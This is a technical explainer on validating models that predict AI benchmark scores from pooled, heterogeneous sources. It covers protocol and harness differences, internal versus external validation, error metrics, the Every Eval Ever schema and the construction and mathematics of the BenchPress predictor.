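# Validating models that predict AI evaluation results from pooled, heterogeneous data

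## What these models predict and what validation must show

Researchers measure what an AI model can do by running it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, with a rule for marking the answers. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model gets right. Benchmarks have multiplied. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, counted 40 language benchmarks in the release of the model Qwen3.5 and 43 benchmarks in the release of Kimi K2.5. They report that such evaluations can cost up to thousands of dollars and take up to several days.

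Several groups try to predict unmeasured evaluation scores by fitting a statistical model to published scores from developers, leaderboards and papers. Validation measures the error in these predictions. It is harder here than in many other fields because scores reported under the same benchmark name were often produced in different ways.

### The pooled score table

An invented example with three AI models and three benchmarks is enough to introduce the terms.

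| | Maths | Coding | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 (developer) | 60 (developer) | 74 (developer) |
| Model B | 70 (developer) | 50 (developer) | 64 (developer) |
| Model C | 60 (leaderboard) | 40 (leaderboard) | missing |

Each entry in the table is a cell, and the party or publication that a score comes from is its source. This is a pooled score table because it mixes developers' reports with a leaderboard. The predictor is the statistical model fitted to the table, while "model" on its own always means the AI model under evaluation. Model C scored ten points below Model B on both maths and coding, so a very simple predictor would subtract ten from Model B's science score of 64 and predict 54 for Model C. Real predictors use a more flexible rule and far more rows. BenchPress, Zeng and Papailiopoulos's predictor, works on 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with scores in 2,604 of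 the 11,172 cells (23.3%).

Whether 54 is a good prediction depends on the protocol, which the arithmetic left out. A protocol is the full set of conditions under which someone produced a score: the prompt, the sampling settings (how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words), the reasoning effort, the tools, the scoring rule and the version of the benchmark. Suppose the leaderboard's protocol lowers every model's score by eight points. Then Model C trails Model B by only two points under the same protocol, and its developer would measure 62 in science, while the leaderboard would measure 54. A prediction of 54 is therefore exactly right for the leaderboard's protocol but eight points too low for the developer's, and the table doesn't specify which protocol the user means.

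### One model, one benchmark, two scores

The gap between two implementations of the same benchmark can be much larger than eight points. In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face, noticed that Meta's language model LLaMA 65B scored far lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. MMLU is a multiple-choice test with four options per question, covering 57 fields of knowledge. Hugging Face staff then ran eight models through three implementations of the test. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* reports that LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 with one implementation and 48.8 with another.

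The cause lay in the evaluation harness, the software that runs a benchmark on a model and computes the score. All three implementations used the same questions and put five worked examples before each one. They differed a little in the wording of the prompt and a good deal in what they counted as an answer:

- The code from MMLU's creators compares the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D. A model that would rather have written some other word entirely still earns the mark if the correct letter beats the other three.
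- HELM, Stanford University's harness, takes the text the model actually generates. If that is not the correct letter, the model gets nothing.
- The harness of EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab, on which the leaderboard ran, compared the probabilities of whole answers, letter and wording together. (This was its version of January 2023.)

Five of the eight models show what this did to the scores.

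| AI model | HELM | Original code | EleutherAI harness | EleutherAI minus HELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.7 | 63.6 | 48.8 | −14.9 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.3 | 58.4 | 45.7 | −12.6 |
| Falcon 40B | 57.1 | 55.8 | 52.7 | −4.4 |
| LLaMA 7B | 33.9 | 35.1 | 34.2 | +0.3 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 25.6 | 26.2 | 33.3 | +7.7 |

The last column shows why pooling these scores is difficult. The EleutherAI harness scored the strongest model fifteen points lower than HELM did and the weakest almost eight points higher, and it lowered Falcon 40B's score so little that Falcon moved from third place to first. Because the shifts vary by model, a single correction can't repair the table. A predictor fitted to HELM scores for some models and EleutherAI scores for others would fit these shifts as if they were differences between the models themselves.

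EleutherAI's contributors later rewrote the MMLU part of the harness to match the original code. A Hugging Face model card for a copy of LLaMA 65B lists a leaderboard score of about 63.8. So the benchmark (MMLU), model (LLaMA 65B) and leaderboard (Open LLM Leaderboard) do not identify a single score without the software version. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, who run a public repository of pooled scores, use the pair of LLaMA scores in *Every Eval Ever* (2026) to argue for storing the protocol with every score.

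Often nobody can trace the cause of a difference in scores this clearly. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) notes that Google's paper reported 71.8% on MMLU for Gemini, while outside researchers measured 65.22%, both using five worked examples. According to the same page, many developers publish too little about their prompts for anyone else to recreate them.

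### Four prediction tasks

"Predicting a benchmark score" covers at least four tasks, and a model's success at one is weak evidence that it will succeed at the others. The invented table can illustrate all four.

1. Filling a missing cell for a known model. This is Model C's science score. The table holds other scores for Model C and other models' scores in science. A researcher can test this task by hiding cells with known scores and predicting them.
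2. Predicting a new AI model. A developer releases Model D, and the table has no row for it. Somebody must run at least a benchmark or two on Model D before a predictor of this kind can place it. An honest test fits the predictor only to models that came out earlier.
3. Predicting a new benchmark. Now a whole column is empty, and the simple rule has no score from which to subtract ten. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only benchmarks with scores for at least eight models, so their error figures concern benchmarks with some history.
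4. Predicting a score from a new source or under a new protocol. The model and the benchmark are both familiar and only the conditions change. LLaMA 65B shows how much can go wrong here. Zeng and Papailiopoulos are candid on the point: BenchPress predicts what the public table would extrapolate to, which may differ from the result of a controlled re-run.

In practice, these tasks occur together. For example, a developer may announce a new model with scores on a benchmark released a month earlier, measured under the developer's own protocol. Validation that only tests how well a predictive model fills in missing cells covers the easiest part of this problem.

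### Kinds of validation

Medical statisticians have long built models that predict a patient's risk from data pooled across hospitals and studies, and their vocabulary carries over well.

The weakest check measures a model's error on the same data used to fit it. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, call the result apparent performance and show that it can make a model look much better than it is. They drew samples of various sizes from a trial with 20,207 patients and fitted a model of death within 28 days to each sample. Ten of the model's fourteen inputs were pure noise. They measured performance with the c statistic, which is 0.5 for a model that ranks patients no better than chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. The model scored 0.815 when fitted to all the patients, but its apparent score in small samples ranged from 0.7 to just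 under 1.

Held-out data remove this optimistic bias. The researcher withholds some scores during fitting and uses them only to measure the error. When the withheld scores come from the same pool as the rest, this is internal validation, and it estimates how well the predictor does on more cases of the same kind. The usual method is a random split, which Collins and colleagues criticise because authors often call the two parts independent although both come from one dataset, and because a researcher who dislikes the result can split again. Pooled score tables add another difficulty. After a random split, most hidden scores still have neighbours in the fitting data that come from the same developer's report and were produced under much the same protocol. The test then measures how well the predictor does on sources already in the fitting data, and leaves the fourth task untested.

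External validation tests a finished model on different but relevant data. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, stress that the model is not refitted at this stage, and they distinguish two aims: reproducibility, where the new data resemble the old, and transportability, where the researcher deliberately picks a different population or setting. The rule against refitting can't be applied exactly to score tables, because a predictor needs a few of a new AI model's scores to place it. The nearest equivalent is to keep the old table and the method fixed and add only those few scores. Leave-one-source-out validation, in which the researcher withholds all the scores from one source at a time, falls between internal and external validation.

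Internal results can overstate how well a model will perform on new data. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a systematic review of models that predict sepsis and related complications after abdominal surgery, reports several pairs of internal and external c statistics. One model fell from 0.892 in internal testing to 0.782 in external validation, and another fell from 0.78 to 0.60. A third barely changed, from 0.738 to 0.730. The model with the highest internal result of these three was among those that fell, so the internal results could not be used to tell which model would keep its performance. Collins and colleagues expect performance to vary between places and periods, and conclude that no one can prove a model permanently valid. Calling a model "validated" is therefore incomplete without saying on what data and for which use.

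Interpolation is prediction inside the range of cases that the data cover, and extrapolation is prediction outside it. If Model B's maths score were hidden, predicting it would be interpolation, because Model A scored higher and Model C lower. Predicting Model C's science score requires a little extrapolation, because Model C is the weakest of the three and the predicted 54 is below both known science scores. Predicting scores for a model far stronger than Model A would require much more. The distinction applies to each condition separately, so predicting a middling model's score on a familiar benchmark still requires extrapolation if the score will come from a harness that no source in the table has used.

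### Measuring the error

Suppose a predictor makes five predictions, and someone then runs the five evaluations. The numbers are again invented.

| Predicted | Observed | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | 70 | 2 |
| 55 | 58 | 3 |
| 81 | 80 | 1 |
| 40 | 44 | 4 |
| 64 | 34 | 30 |

The absolute error is the distance between the predicted and observed score, $|\hat{s} - s|$, in score points. If five predictions have absolute errors of 2, 3, 1, 4 and 30, the mean absolute error is (2 + 3 + 1 + 4 + 30) / 5 = 8. The median absolute error is 3, the middle value of the sorted errors (1, 2, **3**, 4, 30). Some papers use the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared error. It is 13.6 here because squaring makes the 30-point error dominate the average.

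Of the two figures, Zeng and Papailiopoulos use the median because a handful of very large errors would otherwise swamp the result, and it is a fair choice for describing a typical prediction. But the median would still be 3 whether the bad miss were 5 points or 60. If the fifth prediction is the only one for a score from an unfamiliar source, the median hides the error that a user of the pooled table most needs to know about. Reporting both figures, with the largest errors listed by source, would take very little extra work.

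A median error can also look too low because it includes scores the predictor was given. To test BenchPress on new models, Zeng and Papailiopoulos fitted it only to models released before each of 27 targets, then revealed some of the target's own scores. The median error for the typical target was 9.20 points with one revealed score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. Part of this fall occurs because they count each revealed score as an error of zero. For a target with 25 known scores, revealing ten adds ten zeros, so the median of all 25 is only the third smallest of the fifteen actual prediction errors.

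Percentage error divides the absolute error by the observed score. This makes errors comparable across benchmarks with different scales, but even small errors become large percentages when the observed score is near zero. For example, a prediction of 4 for an observed score of 2 is off by two points, or 100%. Zeng and Papailiopoulos had this problem with OmniDocBench 1.5, a test of document reading. When they predicted its scores from the benchmark most correlated with it, the median error was 2.42 points, or 131.9%.

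None of these measures shows whether predictions are too high or too low. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed values. For continuous outcomes such as scores, *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* recommends checking calibration-in-the-large and the calibration slope. Calibration-in-the-large is the mean prediction minus the mean observation. In the example it is 62.4 − 57.2 = 5.2 points, all due to the fifth row. The calibration slope describes agreement across the range of predictions. Its ideal value is 1, and a slope below 1 means that the predictions spread too widely, too high at the top and too low at the bottom. Riley and colleagues warn that the scope for miscalibration grows as the new data differ more from the old. Overall calibration can also look perfect because errors cancel. If a model's predictions are all four points too high for one source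 and four points too low for another of equal size, the mean difference is zero although every prediction is wrong.

A prediction error in points is hard to interpret without the error of a simple baseline for comparison. The usual baseline predicts the benchmark's average score for every model. On the BenchPress table, this baseline has a median error of 10.04 points, against 4.63 for BenchPress itself on held-out cells. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also rebuilt their table from two other collections, HELM and Every Eval Ever, and the predictor's errors were nearly equal, at 2.87 and 2.89 points. But guessing each benchmark's median gave an error of 4.12 points on HELM and 7.00 on Every Eval Ever, so the predictor removed about 30% of the error on HELM and 59% on Every Eval Ever.

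Sophisticated methods do not always do much better than guessing each benchmark's mean score. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) tests kernel ridge regression, a standard technique, on the BenchPress table with up to fifteen scores revealed for each held-out model. Its error stayed close to that of guessing the mean. The paper's own predictor did better, with a root-mean-square error of 0.907 against 1.179.

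The median error of 4.63 points was measured on randomly hidden cells, for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, under whatever mixture of protocols the sources used. Someone using the predictor will want a score outside that set, perhaps for a new model or a harness that no source in the table has tried. Researchers must therefore show that an error measured on old pooled scores is informative about the error on such a prediction.

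## How scores from different sources are pooled

Anyone who builds a pooled score table must decide which scores are similar enough to share a column, and which score to keep when two sources give different values for the same cell. Both decisions depend on why scores for the same model and benchmark differ, and by how much.

### Causes of disagreement

The LLaMA 65B example isolated one cause of score differences, the harness. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that scores from nominally identical evaluations can differ by as much as 20 percentage points, though LLaMA 65B is the only case it describes. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports how much several other causes change scores. The organisation runs benchmarks and collects other people's results. The CORE-Bench figure below comes from the records of Batzner and colleagues.

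| What changed | Model and benchmark | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | LLaMA 65B on MMLU | 14.9 points |
| Prompt and temperature | gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond | 6 points, no more than between identical runs |
| Scaffold | GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified | 11% |
| Scaffold | Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified | 15% |
| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard | 35.6 points |
| Programming interface | OpenAI's models on SWE-bench Verified | 3% (OpenAI's figure) |
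| Programming interface | MiniMax's model on tau-bench | 23 points (MiniMax's figure) |

GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, is among the simplest benchmarks to run. But the four public code libraries that Epoch AI compared all use differently worded instructions, and their default temperature (which controls randomness in the model's choice of words) ranges from 0 to 1. Epoch AI varied both for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, and got average scores between 74% and 80%. That range is weak evidence that the prompt matters, because repeated runs of one implementation varied about as much. If each question is treated as an independent draw, a score of 77% on 198 questions has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.77 \times 0.23 / 198}$, or about three percentage points.

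Tools affect scores far more. In an agentic benchmark, the model works through a task in many steps, using prompts and tools supplied by a scaffold, the software that operates the agent. Differences between scaffolds can badly distort a column of scores, as they do for CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research.

| AI model | Claude Code scaffold | CORE-Agent scaffold |
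|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 42.2 | 51.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.8 | 42.2 |

Opus 4.5 leads Opus 4.1 by 35.6 points with one scaffold and trails it by 8.9 with the other. The percentages all fit a test of 45 tasks, so the 35.6-point lead would be sixteen tasks, while the 8.9-point deficit would be only four and could easily be chance. If a table took each model's score from a different scaffold, the two models would either tie at 42.2 or Opus 4.5 would lead by 26.7 points, depending on which scaffold was used for which model.

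The company that hosts a model and connects it to the harness can also affect its score. Many companies host open models, and Epoch AI ran several of these models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, four times each. Scores differed between hosts for every model, and Epoch AI considers the host the largest source of variation in evaluation results. Some hosts refused requests when busy, and others cut answers short. Epoch AI allowed up to three retries and then marked the question wrong, a rule it does not normally use for the scores it publishes. The scores in this experiment therefore reflect hosting reliability as well as answer quality.

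Reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model reasons before it answers, can go wrong in the same way. When Epoch AI ran gpt-oss 120B on Amazon's hosting service through an intermediary, the setting never reached the service, and the model performed the same at all three effort levels. A source that reported those results in good faith would list three protocols when only one had been run.

Epoch AI expects judge models to have a sizable effect on scores but gives no number. Some benchmarks, such as the factual test SimpleQA, use a second AI model to mark the answers, and in tau-bench a second model plays the user.

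The set of problems behind a benchmark score can also vary. Microsoft's *benchpress score matrix*, the released data behind BenchPress, lists 115 tasks for the retail part of the benchmark τ²-bench but includes a note that the current official version has 114. The difference was larger when OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, because of technical trouble. A model that scores 70% on 477 problems could score anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500.

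Selective reporting is the hardest cause to measure because the evidence is what developers chose not to publish. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that developers' scores may be higher than those from independent reproductions, but they don't estimate by how much. Epoch AI found that developers' scores on GPQA Diamond match independent runs, but that benchmark leaves less room for favourable choices than an agentic one. Agreement on published scores also provides no information about unpublished ones.

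### The Every Eval Ever schema

Every Eval Ever is a project by Batzner and colleagues for storing the protocol beside each score. It consists of a public repository and a schema, which is a fixed list of fields for describing a result. In May 2026 the repository held about 230,000 results covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Each record has five blocks that describe one evaluation run. The last column below shows these blocks for Model C's coding score of 40, from the invented table in the previous section.

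| Block | Contents | Invented record for Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the evaluation and how the contributor obtained the result | Independent leaderboard, copied from its web page |
| Model access | The model's name and the service or local software that ran it | Model C, service unknown |
| Generation settings | Temperature, number of samples, length limit and so on | Temperature 0, the rest missing |
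| Metric meaning | What the number measures, its range, whether higher is better, any stated uncertainty | 40% of problems solved, higher is better |
| Item-level data (optional) | The prompt, output and mark for every question | None |

The source block records whether an evaluation was run by the model's developer, an independent party or the contributor of the record. Researchers need this field to withhold one source at a time. Model access is a separate block because the same model can produce different outputs on different services or on different versions of the same local software.

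The metric block records whether higher or lower scores are better. A score of 0.31 is good on a measure of toxic language, where lower is better, but poor on a coding test. Without the direction, nobody could safely put the two scores in one table.

Item-level data go in a companion file, which can hold single answers, conversations or an agent's full sequence of tool calls. Each question gets a hash, a short code computed from its text and reference answer, so two sources that number their questions differently still produce the same hash for the same question.

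Every Eval Ever keeps conflicting results. Each run gets its own identifier, and contributors can't overwrite an accepted record, so the repository holds both MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B, along with the harness used for each. Anyone who wants a table with one number per cell must still choose between them.

### Three case studies

Batzner and colleagues tested reproducibility by rerunning three older open models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, on fourteen benchmarks from HELM. They compared the scores question by question with HELM's official records, and could do so for 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark.

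The three failures all involved Entity Matching, in which a model decides whether two product listings describe the same item. The official and local runs used the same recipe, random seed and 1,000 question numbers, but they had no questions in common. The runs used different versions of pandas, a widely used data-handling library, which put the product pairs in a different order before the random draw. Matching the runs by question number would have compared answers to different questions without any warning.

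On a test of synthetic reasoning, Pythia scored zero in the official records because its recorded answers were empty. Each answer had begun with a line break, which the harness treated as a signal to stop. In the local run, which used different serving software, Pythia's scores were low but not zero. The item-level records showed that the answers were empty, but Batzner and colleagues had to search HELM's own files to find out why.

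A third benchmark, WikiFact, showed agreement of about 92% for all three models, and here chance is probably enough to explain the rest. WikiFact samples answers at a temperature of 1, so two runs of the same protocol can differ. If a model has probability $p_i$ of earning the mark on question $i$, two runs agree when both succeed or both fail, which has probability $p_i^2 + (1-p_i)^2$. Averaged over all questions, this becomes

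$$\bar{p}^2 + (1-\bar{p})^2 + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i),$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average probability of success. Suppose $\bar{p}$ is 0.5. If every question is a coin toss for the model, two runs agree on half of them. If the model always answers half of the questions correctly and always fails the other half, the variance is 0.25 and the runs agree completely. Agreement below 100% is thus no proof of a changed protocol. The formula fits WikiFact only roughly, because the official files stored one answer per question and the local files five.

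In a pooled table, the average matters more than the individual marks. If 8% of marks differ between two runs, the benchmark score may shift by up to eight points, or not at all if the changes cancel out.

The second case study is about perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so lower is better. Perplexity is $e^{L/N}$, where $L$ is the model's total prediction loss on the text and $N$ is the number of units in it. Some researchers count words, and others count tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads. Batzner and colleagues report perplexity both ways for the same text.

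| AI model | Per token | Per word |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 |

Both columns come from the same total loss and differ only in whether it is averaged over tokens or words. A table that combined OPT's per-token value with Llama's per-word value would show the models 2.07 apart, when the true gap is 5.39 by tokens or 3.50 by words. A single conversion factor can't correct this, because the two models split text differently. Dividing the logarithm of a model's per-word value by the logarithm of its per-token value gives its number of tokens per word, which is 1.05 for OPT and 1.28 for Llama.

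The third study uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In the simplest version, which Batzner and colleagues used, the probability that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - b_i)}},$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and $b_i$ the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and one unit more ability raises it to 73%. They fitted this separately to GPQA Diamond (198 questions, 69 models), JudgeBench (350 questions, 55 models) and Wordle Arena (63 puzzles, 46 models). Wordle Arena's puzzles came out harder in general and more varied in difficulty, from which they suggest that GPQA may saturate sooner.

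That comparison needs some caution because difficulty in this model is relative to the abilities of the models tested, and different groups of models took the three tests. The method is more obviously useful within one benchmark. If a source ran only 477 of 500 problems, known difficulties would show whether the missing 23 were easy or hard, which a table of average scores can't show.

### What partial records cost

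Every Eval Ever accepts records even when most of their fields are empty. Batzner and colleagues chose this because a strict standard would have excluded a large share of existing results. The table shows how often some fields are filled in, giving equal weight to each of the repository's 31 evaluation formats.

| Field | Share filled in |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Link to the benchmark's source | 96% |
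| Identifier of the metric | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty | 30% |
| Hosting service | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Length limit | 23% |

Equal weighting makes the repository's records look more complete than they are. Counted by individual result, the hosting service is missing or unknown in over 98% of cases. Much of this gap comes from results taken from papers, which often omit such details. One organisation, alphaXiv, supplied 71% of all runs in the repository, drawing on papers.

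A researcher estimating the effect of the hosting service could therefore use fewer than one in fifty results, and those come from sources that document their work unusually well. A missing temperature at least shows up as missing. If someone submitted a third LLaMA 65B score without naming the harness, the checking software would issue a warning, but the repository would still accept the record. Any analysis that depends on the harness would then have to exclude that score.

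Inconsistent naming can also split one model's results across two entries. The project's list of its 25 most evaluated models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" (610 runs) and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" (604 runs), and likewise for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unless someone merges such pairs first, a predictor could fill gaps in one row from a second row for the same model, and its measured error would be misleadingly low.

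### How the BenchPress table was built

Zeng and Papailiopoulos began with a few prominent recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and collected scores from each developer's release posts, system cards (safety and capability documents), technical reports and Hugging Face pages. These documents usually include comparisons with competing models, so they added each competitor to the search and continued until they found no new names. They then filled some of the remaining gaps from six leaderboards and score collections. They dealt with duplicate and conflicting scores before fitting any models.

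| Stage | Models | Benchmarks | Scores | Cells filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw collection | 188 | 316 | 4,493 | 7.6% |
| After merging variants | 181 | 304 | 4,177 | 7.6% |
| After removing sparse rows and columns | 84 | 133 | 2,604 | 23.3% |

When merging scores, Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept one setting per model, such as a particular reasoning effort, usually the one its developer features most prominently. They also kept one column per family of benchmarks. Without these rules, a predictor could estimate a model's score at high effort almost directly from its score at medium effort, which would make the error misleadingly low.

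The canonical setting is preferred but not required, so the table includes some scores from other settings. For example, the canonical setting for the coding test HumanEval in Microsoft's data is without tools, but a score with tools is included and flagged if no other exists. For SWE-bench Multimodal, which is in the wider release but outside the 84-by-133 table, any harness published by a laboratory counts as canonical, so two unflagged scores in a column like this may come from different protocols.

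The final step required at least 15 scores for each model and 8 for each benchmark. Removing a model can leave a benchmark with too few scores, and removing a benchmark can do the same to a model, so the filter was repeated until every remaining model and benchmark met its minimum. The filter removed more than half of the models and benchmarks. Together the two steps discarded 42% of the scores.

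Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose these thresholds as a compromise between coverage and density. They report a median error of 4.92 points with no filter, 4.63 with the chosen filter, and 3.83 with a stricter one that required 16 scores per benchmark instead of 8. Each figure covers only the cells that pass its filter, so part of the improvement may come from dropping cells that are hard to predict. The chosen filter and the stricter one both remove models with ten published scores, so neither 4.63 nor 3.83 applies to those models. Filters that required at least ten scores per model kept them and gave errors between 4.52 and 4.79 points.

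### What one value per cell removes

When sources disagreed about a cell, Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept the value from the highest source on this list and used the more recent value to break ties:

1. the release blog post
2. the system card
3. the technical report
4. the Hugging Face model card
5. the leaderboards.

This order is easy to apply and makes the table reproducible. It also means that a developer's announcement always beats an independent leaderboard.

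The BenchPress rule also discards disagreements between sources, which is a greater loss. In the invented table, all of Model C's scores came from a leaderboard whose protocol lowers every score by eight points. Suppose the leaderboard had also tested Model B in maths and measured 62, where the developer reported 70. The model and the benchmark are the same, so the eight-point gap would point to the leaderboard's protocol, although a single pair could also differ by chance. The BenchPress rule would keep the 70 and delete the 62. The table would then hold developers' scores for Models A and B and leaderboard scores for Model C, and readers could not tell from it whether Model C's scores were low because the model is weak or because of the leaderboard's protocol.

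One overlapping cell would not be enough in practice, because the harness effect on MMLU varied from model to model. Researchers need repeated measurements for many models to learn how one source's scores differ from another's.

BenchPress does not use the rejected values in its predictions, but the release stores them as "candidates" next to the chosen score. Zeng and Papailiopoulos give the example of GPT-5.2 on the mathematics contest AIME 2025, where the chosen value is 100, from the release post, and a candidate from the model card is 99. The updated collection of August 26, 2026 has 8,713 chosen scores and 2,756 candidates. Anyone who wants to study differences between sources can start from these candidates.

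Zeng and Papailiopoulos give two incompatible accounts of how much of the table comes from model developers. In describing their data collection, they write that roughly half of the retained scores come from outside the model's own developer. In the caption to their chart of the final table, they write that roughly four in five come from the developer's own materials. Of the 2,604 scores, about 1,300 would be external by the first account and about 520 by the second.

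The first figure may describe the collection before filtering, or it may count scores that one developer published for a competitor's model as external. Both explanations are guesses. The released benchmark table doesn't give the origin of individual scores, but each score record includes a source type and a web address, so counting the records could resolve the discrepancy. Until someone publishes that count, it will be unclear how many independent scores are available for testing the predictor on a source other than the developer.

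### Why the empty cells are not a random sample

More than three quarters of the final table is still empty. The standard guarantees for matrix completion, a family of methods for filling in a table's missing entries, assume that every cell was equally likely to be observed. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that their table violates this assumption, since popular models on popular benchmarks are heavily over-represented. Which cells are filled also depends on release dates, because developers often report newer models on different benchmarks from older ones. Every Eval Ever has a similar bias, with five companies accounting for 23 of its 24 most evaluated AI systems.

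Such gaps are manageable if they depend only on things the table records, such as a model's release date, but more harmful if they depend on the missing score itself. Suppose a developer tests Model D on five benchmarks, gets 80, 75, 70, 50 and 45, and publishes the best three. The published average is 75, while the full average is 64. A predictor that uses only the published scores will tend to overestimate the other two. Testing the predictor by hiding published scores and predicting them can't reveal this error, because the 50 and the 45 were never in the table.

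Even without selective publication, the empty cells are probably harder to predict than the filled ones. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed three quarters of the scores available for fitting each benchmark, errors on its hidden scores rose significantly. Empty cells are concentrated in sparse rows and columns, where the predictor has the least data, whereas hidden test cells come disproportionately from dense ones. The median error of 4.63 points therefore probably understates the error on the cells that users want filled. Running a random sample of the empty cells would measure the difference directly, but it would require paying for some of the evaluations that the predictor is meant to replace.

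## The predictors and where source differences go

The main predictors of benchmark scores describe each AI model and each benchmark with a few numbers, but they have none for the evaluation protocol. If a source's protocol raises its scores, the fitting procedure will attribute the rise to the model, the benchmark or random error. A rise attributed to the model affects every other prediction for that model, while one treated as random error mostly affects only the cell where it arose.

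### How BenchPress makes a prediction

Zeng and Papailiopoulos set out BenchPress in four steps.

BenchPress replaces each percentage score $s$ with its logit, $\log(s/(100-s))$, which spreads out scores that bunch together near 0 and 100. Going from 50% to 55% adds 0.20 on this scale, while going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75. A protocol that adds five points therefore has almost four times the effect at 90% as at 50%. Scores of exactly 0 or 100 would have infinite logits, so BenchPress first moves them slightly inwards. The few benchmarks on other scales, such as Codeforces ratings, keep their original numbers.

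BenchPress standardises each benchmark's known logits by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. A value of 1 then means one standard deviation above the average of the models with a score on that benchmark.

**Fit.** Write $x_{mb}$ for the standardised value of model $m$ on benchmark $b$. The prediction is

$$\hat{x}_{mb} = \bar{x} + (\bar{x}_{m\cdot} - \bar{x}) + (\bar{x}_{\cdot b} - \bar{x}) + u_m \cdot v_b.$$

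The first three terms are a global level, a model offset and a benchmark offset. They come from averages of the known values over the whole table ($\bar{x}$), the model's row ($\bar{x}_{m\cdot}$) and the benchmark's column ($\bar{x}_{\cdot b}$). The last term is the rank-2 correction, $u_{m1}v_{b1} + u_{m2}v_{b2}$, where $u_m$ is a pair of numbers for each model and $v_b$ is a pair for each benchmark. If a model's first number measured its relative strength in coding, for example, the benchmark's first number would measure how much that strength raises scores on the benchmark.

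BenchPress chooses these numbers to minimise

$$\sum_{(m,b)\in\Omega}\left(x_{mb} - \bar{x}_{m\cdot} - \bar{x}_{\cdot b} + \bar{x} - u_m\cdot v_b\right)^2 + \lambda\left(\sum_m \|u_m\|^2 + \sum_b \|v_b\|^2\right),$$

where $\Omega$ is the set of known cells and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The second part is a penalty on large values (regularisation), which matters most for rows and columns with few scores. No formula gives the best $u$ and $v$ together, but if one set is fixed, finding the other is an ordinary penalised regression. BenchPress therefore solves for the models' numbers, then for the benchmarks' numbers, and repeats. This is alternating least squares. The answer can depend on the random starting values, so BenchPress averages the results of ten starts.

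**Invert.** BenchPress multiplies the predicted value by the benchmark's standard deviation, adds the benchmark's mean, and converts the logit back to a percentage.

Standardising makes every column's average zero, so the global level and the benchmark offsets vanish. The prediction becomes $\hat{x}_{mb} = \bar{x}_{m\cdot} + u_m \cdot v_b$, and the stored mean and standard deviation capture the benchmark's difficulty. Each AI model has three fitted numbers (its offset and the two components of $u_m$), and each benchmark has four (its mean, its standard deviation and the two components of $v_b$). The 84 models and 133 benchmarks therefore need 784 fitted numbers for 2,604 scores, or about 3.3 scores per fitted number.

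The model offset compares a model only with others evaluated on the same benchmarks. It is therefore zero both for an average model among strong models on a new benchmark and for an average model among weak models on an old one. The correction has to account for the difference in strength.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose this method after comparing 84 combinations of transform and prediction method. Regressions that predict one benchmark from another were about as accurate but gave no prediction for roughly a sixth of the hidden cells.

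### A protocol effect that BenchPress passes on

Suppose that a model's offset is 0.6 and its correction on some benchmark is 0.3, so the predicted standardised value is 0.9. The known logits on that benchmark have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The predicted logit is then 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.85, and the predicted score is

$$\frac{100}{1+e^{-0.85}} \approx 70\%.$$

Now suppose the developer had run all of the model's evaluations under a favourable protocol, perhaps with a better scaffold, which raised each standardised score by 0.4. The offset is the average of those scores, so it also rises by 0.4. BenchPress fits the correction to what is left after subtracting the offset, so the correction stays the same, ignoring the small change in the benchmarks' own means. The predicted value becomes 1.3, the logit 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.3 = 1.05, and the score about 74%.

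BenchPress's prediction for the benchmark that nobody ran includes the whole advantage from the developer's favourable protocol. The predicted 74% will be good if the developer later runs the benchmark under that protocol, but four points too high if an independent laboratory runs it under an ordinary one.

A favourable protocol may also help on only some benchmarks. If it raised half of the model's scores by 0.8 and left the rest unchanged, the offset would rise by 0.4. On a benchmark where the protocol makes no difference, the prediction would then be too high no matter who ran the evaluation, unless the correction happened to remove the excess.

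The pattern of affected scores decides where a source effect goes.

| Scores that the protocol raises | Where BenchPress puts the rise | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| All of one model's scores | Model offset | Predictions for that model are too high on every benchmark |
| All scores on one benchmark | The benchmark's stored mean | Predictions on that benchmark apply to that protocol |
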